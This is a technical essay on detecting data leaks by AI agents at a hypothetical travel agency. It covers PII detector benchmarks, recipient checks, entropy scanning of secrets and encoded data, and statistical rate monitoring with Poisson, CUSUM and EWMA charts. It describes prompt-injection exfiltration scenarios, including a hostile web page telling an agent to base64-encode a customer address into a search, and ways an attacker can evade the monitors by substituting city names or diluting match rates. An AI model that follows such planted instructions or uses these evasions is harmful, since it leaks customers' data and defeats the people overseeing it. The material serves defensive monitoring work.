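In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of detector on the same material. They had a language model write 13,427 documents in 25 languages, containing 51 types of invented personal data, and tested five detectors on 1,000 of them. They scored each detector twice, first accepting any overlap with the right characters and then requiring an exact match.

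| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | Recall on high-sensitivity items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio's recall of 0.07 is for the "high-sensitivity" category, which covers religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, criminal offences and dates of birth. Card numbers, passport numbers and phone numbers are in the medium category. A rule can hardly recognise that "she was diagnosed with asthma" is medical information, so the figure mostly shows that Presidio isn't built for such statements. It is weak evidence of how often Presidio would miss a passport number.

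The task may also have been easy for the language models because, as Vats and colleagues acknowledge, generated text tends to state a person's religion or illness in distinctive words. The sensitivity categories are uncertain because human checkers agreed on them only weakly after Vats and colleagues corrected for chance (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Privacy Filter's score falls by two-thirds when the match has to be exact. One possible reason is that the model sometimes includes the space before an item, as Sadani and Kumar (2026) report in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*. An extra space would fail an exact match but make no difference to somebody trying to stop a leak. In a more practical test, Sadani and Kumar masked everything the model found in 100 synthetic documents, such as invoices and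 payslips, and about 25% of the personal data was still readable.

Vats and colleagues also compared how well the tools detected full and partial items. Presidio found 23% of the items that were written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The language models' advantage matters because a name and those four digits can be enough to pass a bank's security questions.

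Presidio's recall on obfuscated items was 7%. This figure doesn't separate placeholders such as "[NAME]" from strings with scanning errors, such as a letter O in place of a zero. The placeholders no longer contain the personal data, so a detector is arguably right not to flag them, but a person could still read the strings with scanning errors.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten existing datasets and tested eight systems, none of them a general language model, on a sample of 1,398 texts. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of only 0.1385. It found 12.7% of the identifiers and none of the 23 card numbers, although it had found every card number in Stantchev's test.

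Much of this is due to how Jha built the benchmark. The largest category, about a quarter of the items, is accounting tags from company reports, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data. Jha also merged more than 80 kinds of label into 48. "Person" includes height and eye colour, and "credit card" includes security codes and the names of card issuers, so a detector that correctly ignores the word "Visa" loses marks.

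The card numbers themselves may also be a problem. Hsu and Berlin quote one, 6518154446209804, from AI4Privacy, whose datasets are also among Jha's sources. Its Luhn total is 76, so it fails the checksum, and a detector that requires a valid checksum would reject it. If many of the invented card numbers in Jha's sample are like this, that could help explain why Presidio found none.

### Cisco's detector and the disagreement over labels

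In a study published in October 2026, Hsu and Berlin examined the labels directly. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier, had GPT-5 Mini label 1.12 million texts from 77 datasets using those definitions, and trained a small model on the labelled texts.

Hsu and Berlin compared their model with other detectors under the same limit on false alarms. A detector gives each text a score for each type of identifier, and a lower threshold finds more real items but also causes more false alarms. They ran every detector on 100,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat. For each detector and each type, they chose the lowest threshold that caused false alarms in at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall on the test datasets at those thresholds. Recall measured this way is a much better guide to daily use than a score from a dataset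 in which nearly every text contains personal data.

Even at 0.1%, false alarms add up because the limit applies to each type separately. With Larkfield's 10,000 messages a day, the limit allows 10 false alarms a day per type, or 120 across all 12. The real number could be higher or lower, since Larkfield's messages contain more booking references and passport numbers than ordinary chatbot conversations.

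Hsu and Berlin then compared their new labels with the original ones in an AI4Privacy dataset. For card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers, between 59% and 86% of the texts labelled positive in either set were positive only in the original set. One such text, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", was originally labelled as containing a passport number, but not in the new set because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. A word that directly named the type of identifier appeared in 54.2% of the texts that were positive in both sets, but in only 0.24% of those that were positive only in the original set.

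This greatly affects recall, because the labels determine which items count as real. Suppose the original labels mark 100 texts as containing a passport number, and the new ones keep only the 30 that mention a passport. A detector that finds 27 of those 30 and none of the other 70 has a recall of 90% under the new labels and 27% under the original ones.

The actual results show changes of about this size:

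| Detector and type of identifier | Recall, new labels | Recall, original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, social security numbers | 92.3% | 23.7% |
| Cisco, driving licence numbers | 90.9% | 30.6% |
| GLiNER2 (a version from Fastino), passport numbers | 82.5% | 19.7% |
| Cisco, email addresses | 99.9% | 100% |

The choice of labels hardly affects results for email addresses, because their format is enough to identify them. For the other types, a recall figure means very little unless the reader knows who labelled the data and by what definition. The choice of labels can also change the measured gap between two detectors. On IP addresses in another dataset, Cisco's model beat NVIDIA's version of GLiNER by 0.4 percentage points under the original labels and by about 27 points under the new ones, which also count addresses inside web links.

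Cisco's model was the best or joint best in most comparisons under both sets of labels, although it was trained only on the new ones. This is reasonable evidence that the model is a good detector, but weaker evidence that the new labels are right. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the disagreements in the AI4Privacy data, and they chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. OpenAI also reported label errors in an AI4Privacy dataset, which it found by reviewing its own model's apparent mistakes. Corrections made that way are more likely to raise a model's score than to lower it.

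There is a case for using the original labels to catch leaks. If YV9022888 is a customer's passport number, an agent that sends it to the wrong person has leaked it, whether or not the message contains the word "passport". A detector that depends on context will tend to miss the leak when the context is missing, and an agent filling in a form or a web address may provide none. Larkfield can catch such leaks by comparing these strings with the passport numbers in its own records.

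### The same address, two recipients

Suppose a Larkfield customer, Nadia Brandt, asks where the company will send her tickets. The support agent replies, "The address on file is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." An hour later, a stranger writes that he has found Ms Brandt's suitcase and would like to return it, and the agent sends him the same sentence.

The first message is good service and the second is exfiltration, but both produce the same match. A detector that examines only the message must either report both, raising a false alarm on the first, or report neither and miss the leak. Neither better training nor a different threshold can solve this, because the two messages get the same score. A detector that also examines the earlier conversation might catch the leak, though the stranger has every reason to make his request sound normal.

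The detector must therefore check the recipient as well as the string. Larkfield can look up the address in its customer records, find that it belongs to Ms Brandt, and check whether the message is going to her email address or account. For tool arguments, Larkfield can list the permitted recipients of each type of data, as it does for its credentials. For example, an airline may receive the passport numbers of passengers on its own flights, but a web search should never contain a passport number.

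In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the general principle, which she called contextual integrity. On this view, a disclosure is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms it is shared. *MuPPET* (2026), which cites her work, tests whether AI assistants respect such norms in conversations with several people. A recipient check is harder to apply in group conversations, because a single reply can reach both the customer and somebody who shouldn't see her address.

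Some systems try to apply the principle to everything an agent does, including its tool calls, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that they can require a lot of resources or be tied to particular software. A simple lookup needs fewer resources, but it would wrongly stop the agent from sending an itinerary to a customer's husband, or to the customer herself if she writes from a new email address. And if the stranger has broken into Ms Brandt's email account, the recipient's address will match and the lookup will let the message through.

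## Entropy as a sign of secrets and encoded data

Checking the recipient helps only once the scanner has recognised something sensitive in the message. Scanners often rely on string entropy to find keys with no fixed format and data that the agent has encoded, compressed or encrypted, because such strings tend to look more random than English words. This works reasonably well on long random keys but badly on short keys and passwords, and many harmless strings score as high as real secrets.

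### Calculating string entropy

String entropy is Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, computed from the characters of a single string:

```
H = −Σ p log2 p
```

Here p is a character's share of the string, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. The result is in bits per character.

In "passport", which has eight characters, p and s each appear twice (a share of 1/4), while a, o, r and t each appear once (1/8). The base-2 logarithm of 1/4 is −2 and that of 1/8 is −3, so the calculation is:

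```
p, s:         2 × (1/4 × 2) = 1.0
a, o, r, t:   4 × (1/8 × 3) = 1.5
Total:                        2.5 bits per character
```

A string that repeats one character scores 0, and a string scores highest when all its characters differ.

The formula ignores the order of the characters, so it doesn't measure how hard a string is to guess. The alphabet contains 26 different letters and scores log2 26, or 4.70, although anyone can predict every letter of it. This causes errors in practice. When Mishra ran GitHub Autopilot on real code, its entropy check flagged a constant that lists the characters a web address may contain unescaped, which are essentially the alphabet, the ten digits and a few punctuation marks.

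The score can also make a weak password look strong. If a Larkfield employee chooses "Summer2026!", it scores 3.10 bits per character, or 34 bits over its 11 characters. An attacker who guesses that the password is a season followed by one of ten recent years and an exclamation mark has 40 possibilities to try, which is 5.3 bits. How hard a password is to guess depends on how someone chose it, which a scanner can't measure.

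### Thresholds and the length of the string

A scanner reports a string when its entropy passes a threshold, which depends on the characters the string uses. Hexadecimal strings use 16 characters (0 to 9 and a to f), so their entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character. Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as text, uses 64 characters (letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash), so its maximum is 6 bits per character.

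The documentation for *detect-secrets*, an open-source scanner from Yelp, gives default entropy thresholds of 4.5 for base64 strings and 3.0 for hexadecimal ones. Tartufo, another open-source scanner, has used the same thresholds. It now has a single sensitivity setting, 75 by default, and its source code multiplies the maximum entropy for the character set by that percentage. The default thresholds are still the same, since the maximum is 6 for base64 and 4 for hexadecimal.

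The maximum of 6 is out of reach for short strings. In a string of n characters, each character makes up at least 1/n of the total, so the entropy can't exceed log2 n. A 20-character key therefore scores at most 4.32 and can never pass a threshold of 4.5, however random it is. Even a string with no repeated characters needs 23 of them to pass. Random keys usually do repeat some characters, so they need to be longer still:

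| Length of key | Highest possible entropy | Average for a random base64 key |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| 24 | 4.58 | 4.25 |
| 32 | 5.00 | 4.56 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 5.18 |

A threshold of 4.5 would miss about 19 in 20 random 24-character keys, because a key of that length passes only if at most one character repeats, and that character appears only twice. At 32 characters, the average entropy is barely above the threshold, and many keys would still fail. The hexadecimal threshold is easier to meet, since a random 32-character hexadecimal key averages 3.61. Entropy should therefore catch most of the unprefixed Microsoft gateway keys, which were the most common type in Gorijala's collection and which most scanners missed.

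Dividing each score by the highest possible for a string of that length is a poor remedy, because any short word without a repeated character then gets the top score. This includes "Larkfield", since the formula treats "L" and "l" as different characters. Many scanners skip short strings instead. The entropy check in tartufo, for example, covers only runs of more than 20 base64 or hexadecimal characters.

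### Passwords, commit hashes and file names

"Summer2026!" has an entropy of 3.10 bits per character, far below the base64 threshold. It exceeds the hexadecimal threshold, but that applies only to hexadecimal strings. For passwords like this, the *detect-secrets* documentation recommends looking for variable names such as "password" and ignoring the value. It also notes that the tool will miss `login = "hunter2"`, where neither the name nor the value looks suspicious. The tool would probably also miss an agent telling a stranger, "You can get in with Summer2026!"

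Commit hashes, which identify saved changes in a code repository, can cause false alarms. They normally have 40 hexadecimal characters, are public within a project and don't grant access to anything. But a random 40-character hexadecimal API key has the same statistical properties, and both average about 3.70 bits of entropy per character. No entropy threshold or other calculation on the string alone can tell them apart.

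Basak and colleagues found many commit hashes among the scanners' false reports. In the benchmark they used, the "Other" category consists of random strings and harmless identifiers such as commit hashes, and only 524 of its 66,690 candidates were real secrets. Coding agents print commit hashes often, so an entropy check on Larkfield's agents would raise many false alarms. Larkfield could avoid many of these by looking up each 40-character hexadecimal string in its own repositories and ignoring any that identify a commit.

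File paths can cause false positives because the slash belongs to the base64 character set, so a scanner can mistake a whole path for one base64 string. For example, `Exports/2026/JulyBookings/QuickViewFlightMap` has an entropy of 4.70 bits per character, compared with an average of 4.78 for a random 40-character key. A threshold high enough to exclude the path would also exclude many real keys.

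Basak and colleagues give another example, in which TruffleHog scored a long key-like string at 4.08 and the harmless "ThisIsAReallyLongString" at 4.11. The entropy formula gives about 4.12 for the key-like string and 4.09 for the harmless one, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. This hardly weakens their point, because a difference of 0.03 is too small to tell a key from a harmless string.

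Some tools therefore look for words. An optional filter in *detect-secrets* uses a small trained model to discard strings that don't look like gibberish. It is off by default because it would also discard passwords made of ordinary words. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post prompted by a suggestion to the Gitleaks project, tests byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to split text into common pieces. "ThisIsAReallyLongString" should split into a few familiar words, while a random key of the same length breaks into many short fragments. The post argues that entropy "leaves a lot to be desired" for secrets with no fixed format. Both methods should help rule out file names, but they can't rule out commit hashes, which look as random as keys. They also make passwords like "Summer2026!" harder to find.

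### Entropy as a fallback for broken rules

Scanners often run an entropy check alongside their format rules, to catch keys that the rules miss. Mishra's boundary tests happened to measure how well this works. For each of the five Autopilot rules that mishandled a final hyphen, Mishra tested 120 credentials ending in one. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Credential | Its own rule reported it | Only the entropy fallback reported it | Nothing reported it |
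|---|---|---|---|
| SendGrid key | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Google Cloud key | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| OpenAI key | 101 | 19 | 0 |
| Google login token | 107 | 0 | 13 |
| JSON Web Token | 106 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 314 (52.3%) | 139 (23.2%) | 147 (24.5%) |

The fallback caught every Google Cloud and OpenAI key that the rules missed, and none of the other credentials. This is because the regular expression that selects strings for it only matches text between quotation marks that consists of at least 20 letters, digits or symbols from a short list that doesn't include the dot.

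The last part of a SendGrid key is long and random enough to pass the threshold easily, but it follows a dot instead of a quotation mark, so the scanner never calculates its entropy. The scanner misses Google login tokens and JSON Web Tokens for the same reason, since they also contain dots. Mishra checked that none of Autopilot's filters for harmless strings had rejected the missed keys.

The 139 credentials that the fallback caught got a lower priority. Autopilot rates a leaked OpenAI key as critical and a Google Cloud key as high, but it rates everything from the fallback as medium, because an entropy match doesn't identify the type of credential. A security team that handles critical alerts first might not get to a working OpenAI key caught by the fallback until the next day.

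The quotation marks would be a bigger problem for agents. Keys in source code are usually in quotation marks, but an agent writing an email or filling in a web address often won't use them. In Mishra's tests on web addresses and two kinds of configuration file, the format rules missed about 0.2% of keys, and the fallback caught none of those.

Larkfield could have its fallback examine any long run of characters, with or without quotation marks, and add the dot to the characters it allows. The fallback would then catch SendGrid keys that end in a hyphen, but it would also score website names and file names with extensions, some of which would pass the threshold. Known-value matching avoids this trade-off for Larkfield's own SendGrid key. The fallback is more useful for credentials missing from Larkfield's list of known values.

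### Encoded text

Base64 is an obvious choice for an attacker who wants the agent to encode the data, because any programming language can produce it and it passes safely through email and web addresses. It turns every three characters of plain English text into four, and anybody can reverse it without a key.

Suppose a hostile web page tells Larkfield's agent to encode Nadia Brandt's address and put the result in a web search. "14 Mill Lane, Ashford" becomes:

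```
MTQgTWlsbCBMYW5lLCBBc2hmb3Jk
```

A person can see that the encoded string is odd, but its entropy is 4.21, only slightly above the original address's 4.07 and below the threshold of 4.5. The address is too short. A longer passage would score higher, so the threshold is better at catching the theft of a whole customer file than of one address.

Decoding the string is much more effective because the address then appears in plain text, and Larkfield can compare it with its customer records. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* detector similarly looks for secrets inside base64-encoded text. The scanner can try decoding any run of base64 characters, even one without a high entropy score, and keep the result if it is readable.

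If the agent encrypted the data before writing it in base64, decoding the string still leaves it unreadable. The scanner can then only judge whether the string looks like encrypted data, which requires a reasonable amount of text. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (Ulltveit-Moe and Oleshchuk, 2013) examines how to recognize encrypted data in the alarms of network intrusion detectors, which can contain pieces of private traffic. Its method relies on equally long samples of encrypted data having nearly the same entropy, while the entropy of English passages varies.

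They simulated sets of 50 samples, using English from a standard collection of texts and random data in place of encrypted data. They could reliably tell ordinary English from base64-encoded random data only when the samples were at least 100 bytes long, or about 100 characters. That result applies to 50 samples taken together, not to a single message. An attacker who wants one passport number needs far fewer than 100 characters, so this kind of test is better suited to detecting a steady stream of messages to the same destination than a single theft.

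### Compressed and encrypted files

Larger blocks give the scanner more data to measure, but many ordinary files also have high entropy. Compression removes repeated patterns, and what remains looks almost random. Most common file types are compressed, including zip archives, photographs, videos and Microsoft Office documents. Larkfield's agents send itineraries as PDFs, which usually contain a lot of compressed content too, so ordinary itineraries would constantly set off an alarm on high-entropy attachments.

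De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, measured the entropy of encrypted and compressed data in blocks of 2,048 bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the maximum entropy is 8 bits per byte. The entropy of encrypted data overlapped with that of zip and rar archives, JPEG images and MP3 audio. Of the eight formats they plotted, only PNG images were clearly distinguishable from encrypted data by entropy.

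They then trained neural networks to make the same distinction from the frequencies of all 256 byte values, instead of reducing them to one number. The networks were about 82% accurate on 512-byte fragments and about 92% accurate on 8-kilobyte fragments. Short fragments are difficult because each byte value appears only twice on average in 512 bytes, compared with 32 times in 8 kilobytes. With so few appearances, chance differences hide the slight unevenness that compression leaves.

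Those averages exclude xz, a format that compresses especially well. On xz fragments of up to 2 kilobytes, the networks did no better than a coin toss, and at 8 kilobytes they reached about 70%. The results also depend on which formats are tested. *ENCOD* (2020), the first version of the study, covered fewer formats and no video, and reported 86% accuracy on 512-byte fragments.

Even with 92% accuracy, the classifier will raise many false alarms when nearly all files are harmless. If Larkfield sends 1,000 compressed attachments a day and the classifier is wrong about 8% of them, it will mislabel 80 as encrypted. De Gaspari and colleagues advise against using any one of these methods to make automatic decisions such as blocking traffic.

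De Gaspari and colleagues deliberately worked with fragments because investigators and network monitors often have only part of a file. Larkfield's checkpoint on an agent's email receives the whole attachment, so it can open a zip archive or a PDF and scan the text inside, which makes the entropy of the closed file largely irrelevant. The main concern is attachments that the checkpoint can't open, such as password-protected archives, which Larkfield could reasonably hold until somebody has looked at them.

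Encryption doesn't hide data if the key is sent with it. Gorijala's tool could recover encrypted credentials on websites where this happened. An agent might make the same mistake by sending an encrypted file and its password in one message, but a careful attacker would prevent this.

### Randomness tests

Statisticians have other ways of checking whether data is random. The chi-square test compares how often each byte value appears with how often it should appear if all values were equally likely:

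```
χ² = Σ (N − E)² / E
```

N is the number of times a byte value appears, and E is the expected number, the length of the data divided by 256. In a block of 2,048 bytes, E is 8. A value that appears 8 times adds nothing to the total, and one that appears 12 times adds 4² / 8 = 2. For random data, the total averages about 255. A much higher total means some values appear too often. A much lower total is also suspicious, because chance rarely spreads values so evenly.

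Like entropy, chi-square does not depend on the order of the data. The US standards institute NIST publishes a set of 15 tests, some of which check order, such as by looking for runs and repeated sequences. A third method, HEDGE, combines chi-square with three of the NIST tests and classifies data as random only if it passes all of them.

De Gaspari and colleagues compared all three methods with their neural network. Chi-square was inaccurate at every fragment size. HEDGE improved on longer fragments but remained roughly 10 percentage points less accurate than the network, and the NIST tests matched the network only at 8 kilobytes. Randomness tests are therefore somewhat better than entropy for large blocks that the scanner can't open. They are no use for individual keys, because a 40-character key is far too short to contain most of the 256 byte values even once.

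### Comparing each field with its own past

A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every output channel, although the channels carry very different text. Larkfield's agents put ordinary phrases into web searches, random-looking references into airline booking forms, and compressed PDFs into emails. A score of 4.2 would be normal in a booking form but odd in a web search.

The scanner could instead learn the usual range of entropy for each tool and field. The search "hotels near lisbon airport" scores 3.61. If searches of about that length have nearly always scored below 4.0, the encoded version of Ms Brandt's address stands out at 4.21, even though that is under the general threshold of 4.5. The scanner has to compare strings of similar length, or every unusually long search will look suspicious.

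Nobody appears to have published a test of this on agents. The closest work is by Ulltveit-Moe and Oleshchuk, who measured how much entropy varied between alarms for each of 32 intrusion detection rules. Precise rules that always matched the same attack showed no variation, while a deliberately bad rule that sampled every tenth packet showed the most. This suggests that a source of text can have a characteristic range of entropy. But most of their data came from one home network between 2009 and 2011, and they were looking for rules that exposed too much private data, not for data theft.

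An attacker can evade this method by instructing the agent to replace each character of a key with a city name and search for the cities a few at a time. The searches would have the entropy of normal travel searches, and at a travel agency even a person reading them might not notice anything unusual.

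## Tracking the rate of matches over time

Larkfield can also compare its daily match rate, such as 4 matches per 10,000 messages, with its rates on earlier days. The baseline is the match rate Larkfield expects when nothing is wrong. A rise above the baseline can reveal a leak, but this works much better for leaks that are large or last for days than for a single stolen key.

### What to count

Suppose an agent leaks 500 customer records. It could put them all in one message or send 500 messages with one record each. For comparison, suppose the scanner also makes a harmless mistake and flags the same hotel phone number in 500 itineraries. These events look quite different depending on what the scanner counts:

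| What the scanner counts | One message with 500 records | 500 messages with one record each | One phone number in 500 itineraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Matches | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Distinct values | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Larkfield counts flagged messages, usually four a day. If one message contained 500 records, the day's total would rise only from 4 to 5, and nobody would notice. Counting distinct values catches both leaks, and the phone number barely affects that count. But if an agent sent the same payment key to 500 strangers, the distinct count would rise by only one, so Larkfield should probably keep both counts.

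The number of matches also depends on how busy the agents are. If they send 20,000 messages one day instead of 10,000, Larkfield should expect about 8 false matches instead of 4. Dividing by the number of messages corrects for this. Matches per million characters works better for logs and files, which vary widely in length, and matches per thousand tool calls works better for an agent that mostly calls tools.

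When matches are divided by activity, a hijacked agent could dilute its match rate by sending thousands of harmless messages. Errico and colleagues describe a related trick in which one agent generates distracting activity while another exfiltrates data. Larkfield can guard against dilution by watching the raw match count and the message volume as well as the rate.

Larkfield must also decide how to group matches when counting them. Ten matches in a day spread across several airlines and hotels are less worrying than ten sent to one new address, and only a count by destination shows the difference. Errico and colleagues recommend limiting API calls separately for each user and each tool, and the same grouping would work for counting matches.

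The length of the counting period also affects which leaks are detected. If six real matches occur within an hour on a day with three false ones, the daily total is nine, which is high but not extraordinary. But with four false matches a day spread evenly over 24 hours, Larkfield would expect four or more in the same hour only about once in four years, so an hourly count would reveal this leak almost immediately. A slow leak of two or three extra matches a day would barely affect any single hour, so detecting it requires a longer period.

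### Why a rate helps when single matches are unreliable

At Larkfield, at most about one report in 41 is correct, so a single report is weak evidence of exfiltration. But false matches mostly come from the same formats, such as booking references and file names, in the same kinds of message. This makes their total predictable enough to serve as the baseline, even though nobody can predict any one of them.

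If the scanner flags 15 messages on a day when Larkfield expects 4, about 11 are unexplained. Someone still has to find out which 11, and the cause may be innocent. But if the baseline is 4 and the matches are independent, chance alone would produce a day with 15 or more matches about once every 137 years.

The daily rate can't reveal a single leaked key, because it only raises the day's total from 4 to 5, which often happens by chance. Any leaks that were already happening when Larkfield measured its baseline also count as normal.

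### Setting a daily limit

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period if they are independent and happen at a constant average rate. With a baseline of b matches a day, the probability of exactly x matches is:

```
P(x) = e^(−b) × b^x / x!
```

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √b. Factories have long used this to monitor defects. In the basic method, which Weiß (2023), in *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, calls a c-chart, the user plots each count and investigates any that fall outside fixed limits. A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

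```
limit = b + 3√b
```

This formula also shows the cost of a noisy scanner:

| False matches a day | Limit | Largest leak that an average day can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 130 | 30 |
| 200 | 242 | 42 |

With a baseline of 100, an agent could leak 30 records on an average day without passing the limit. The baseline of 200 is roughly what Larkfield would get from the rule that flags any 16-digit number with a valid card checksum. Reducing false matches therefore saves staff time and makes smaller leaks visible. Because the limit's margin grows with the square root of the baseline, Larkfield must cut false matches by three-quarters to halve the size of leak that can go undetected.

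With a baseline of 4 matches a day, Larkfield raises an alarm at 11 or more. The Poisson formula gives a 0.284% chance of this on a normal day, or one false alarm in about 352 days. If a leak doubles the average to 8, the chance of an alarm rises to 18.4% a day, and the average wait for one is about 5.4 days. By then, roughly 22 extra messages have gone out.

Statisticians call the average number of periods before an alarm the average run length. A good rule has a long average run length when nothing is wrong and a short one after a change. Larkfield can adjust the balance between false alarms and slow detection by moving the limit, but only in large steps, because counts are whole numbers. Alarming at 10 would give a false alarm about every 123 days, and alarming at 12 about every 1,093 days.

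These figures assume that Larkfield knows its baseline exactly. If it has averaged 4 matches a day over only 30 days, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.3 and 4.7. Alarming at 11 would then give a false alarm about every 1,570 days if the true rate is 3.3, or about every 111 days if it is 4.7. Larkfield would need several months of records to estimate the false alarm rate with much confidence.

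### Adding up small excesses

A daily limit is checked against only the current day's count. With a baseline of 4 matches a day, five days of 9 matches each would be very unusual, but none of them would reach the limit of 11. A chart that carries information over from previous days can detect this.

One option is to add up each day's difference from the baseline. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) point out the problem with this, which is that the random differences also add up. Even if nothing changes, the total tends to wander further from zero as time passes. The slides' remedy is to subtract a little more than the baseline each day. The result is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

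```
S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's count − k)
```

The sum starts at 0, and k is the reference value. On a normal day the count is usually below k, so the sum falls, but never below 0. Without this floor, the sum would become very negative over a quiet month, and a later leak would first have to bring it back up to 0.

The reference value depends on the size of the rise that Larkfield wants to detect. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) defines the CUSUM through the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is after the change divided by how probable it was before. If Larkfield wants to detect a doubling from an average of 4 matches a day to 8, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities for a count of x is 2^x × e^(−4), and its natural logarithm is x ln 2 − 4. Dividing by ln 2 gives x − 4/ln 2, so the reference value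 k is 4/ln 2, or 5.77. Six or more matches in a day are therefore evidence of a doubling, and five or fewer are evidence against it.

For any baseline μ0 and raised mean μ1, Knoth, in *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1*, gives the same reference value as a formula:

```
k = (μ1 − μ0) / (ln μ1 − ln μ0)
```

Larkfield sets the limit at 10 and gets the following counts over nine days. The table also includes a moving average, explained below.

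| Day | Matches | Matches − 5.77 | CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.77 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.77 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.77 | 0 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.23 | 3.46 | 4.68 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.23 | 3.69 | 4.81 |
| 7 | 9 | 3.23 | 6.92 | 5.23 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.23 | 9.15 | 5.51 |
| 9 | 7 | 1.23 | 10.38 | 5.66 |

The CUSUM passes 10 on day nine, although no day reaches 11 and the daily limit raises no alarm. The sum was last at zero on day three, so the rise probably began around day four, and an investigator can start with messages from then on. There were 45 matches from day four to day nine, compared with an expected 24.

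The last column shows an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Each day's value is 10% of that day's count plus 90% of the previous day's value, so older days gradually lose their influence. For baselines of 2 and 5, Weiß chose limits that give a false alarm about every 370 periods. Scaling these limits to a baseline of 4 gives an upper limit of about 5.24. The moving average is just below this limit on day seven and above it on day eight.

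The one-day difference between the two charts means little, because they have different false-alarm rates and this is a single invented example. Both are good at detecting modest rises that persist, but neither helps much against an attacker who leaks one record a day. Such a leak raises the average to 5, still below the reference value, so the CUSUM keeps falling back to zero and an alarm could take months. A leakage budget, which caps the total that may leave, is better suited to slow leaks.

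### Choosing the CUSUM limit

Larkfield should first decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm, then find the limit that gives that rate. There is seldom an exact formula for this. Polunchenko explains that the average run length is the solution of an integral equation, which usually has to be solved by computer.

A standard mathematical guarantee gives Larkfield a rough answer. If the counts are Poisson with the assumed baseline, the average number of days between false alarms is at least the ratio of the two means raised to the power of the limit. Here the ratio is 2 and the limit is 10, so the average is at least 2^10 = 1,024 days. After a doubling, the average wait for an alarm is between five and six days. The wait is much the same with the daily limit, but that has a false alarm every 352 days.

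Larkfield could instead accept a false alarm about once a year. A limit of 8.5 guarantees at least 362 days between false alarms, and in the table it would have raised the alarm earlier, on day eight.

Software gives more exact answers. Knoth's *pois.cusum.crit* documents a function in the statistics language R that finds the smallest limit that keeps the time between false alarms at or above a chosen target. Another function in the same package calculates both the reference value and the limit from the desired time between false alarms and the acceptable delay in detecting a change. In Knoth's example, the baseline is 0.52 events a period. Getting one false alarm in 500 periods and an average delay of 7 requires a reference value of 0.948 and a limit of 3.83, which corresponds to detecting a rise to 1.56. An agent with about one false match every two days could therefore have a false alarm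 every 500 days, and Larkfield would detect a tripling of its match rate within about a week on average.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, among methods with the same average time between false alarms, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change. But the proof applies only if the data follow the assumed distributions before and after the change, which is unlikely for real match counts.

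### Bursts and weekly cycles

Matches at Larkfield are unlikely to be independent. If an airline's website fails, the agent may retry the booking five times and trigger the same false match each time. These bursts make the variance of the counts larger than the mean, so high counts are more common than the Poisson formula predicts.

Weiß simulated this with a moving-average chart set to give a false alarm about every 370 periods. When the variance was five-thirds of the mean, false alarms came about every 93 periods for a baseline of 5, although the average count had not changed. The increase would be larger for Larkfield's daily limit. Suppose its counts have a mean of 4 and the same ratio of variance to mean, and follow the negative binomial distribution, one of the two bursty patterns that Weiß tested. Alarming at 11 would then give a false alarm about every 52 days instead of every 352.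 Larkfield would have to raise the limit to 14 to get back to a false alarm about every 326 days, and a leak that added 9 matches to an average day would then not set off an alarm.

When setting up a chart, it is easy to miss that counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Weiß illustrates this with counts of particles on 200 silicon wafers, using the first 50, which had a mean of 1.48, to set up the charts as though the counts were Poisson. The basic chart should have raised a false alarm about once in 239 wafers, but it raised one at the thirteenth of the remaining wafers, and the moving average chart raised one at the thirty-first. The variance of the first 50 counts was 2.6 times their mean, so comparing the two would have revealed the mistake. Larkfield can make the same check by dividing the variance of its past daily counts by their mean. If the result is well above 1,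 the Poisson limits are too low. Counting distinct values should also help, since five retries of one booking then count as one match.

Lower match rates on weekends cause a different problem. Suppose Larkfield averages 5.2 matches on weekdays and 1 on Saturdays and Sundays, which is still 4 a day over the week. A threshold of 11 matches now gives a false alarm about every 79 days, almost always on a weekday. Seven matches on a Saturday would be highly suspicious but wouldn't raise an alarm. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends mostly solve this problem, and a travel agency would presumably need others for the holiday season.

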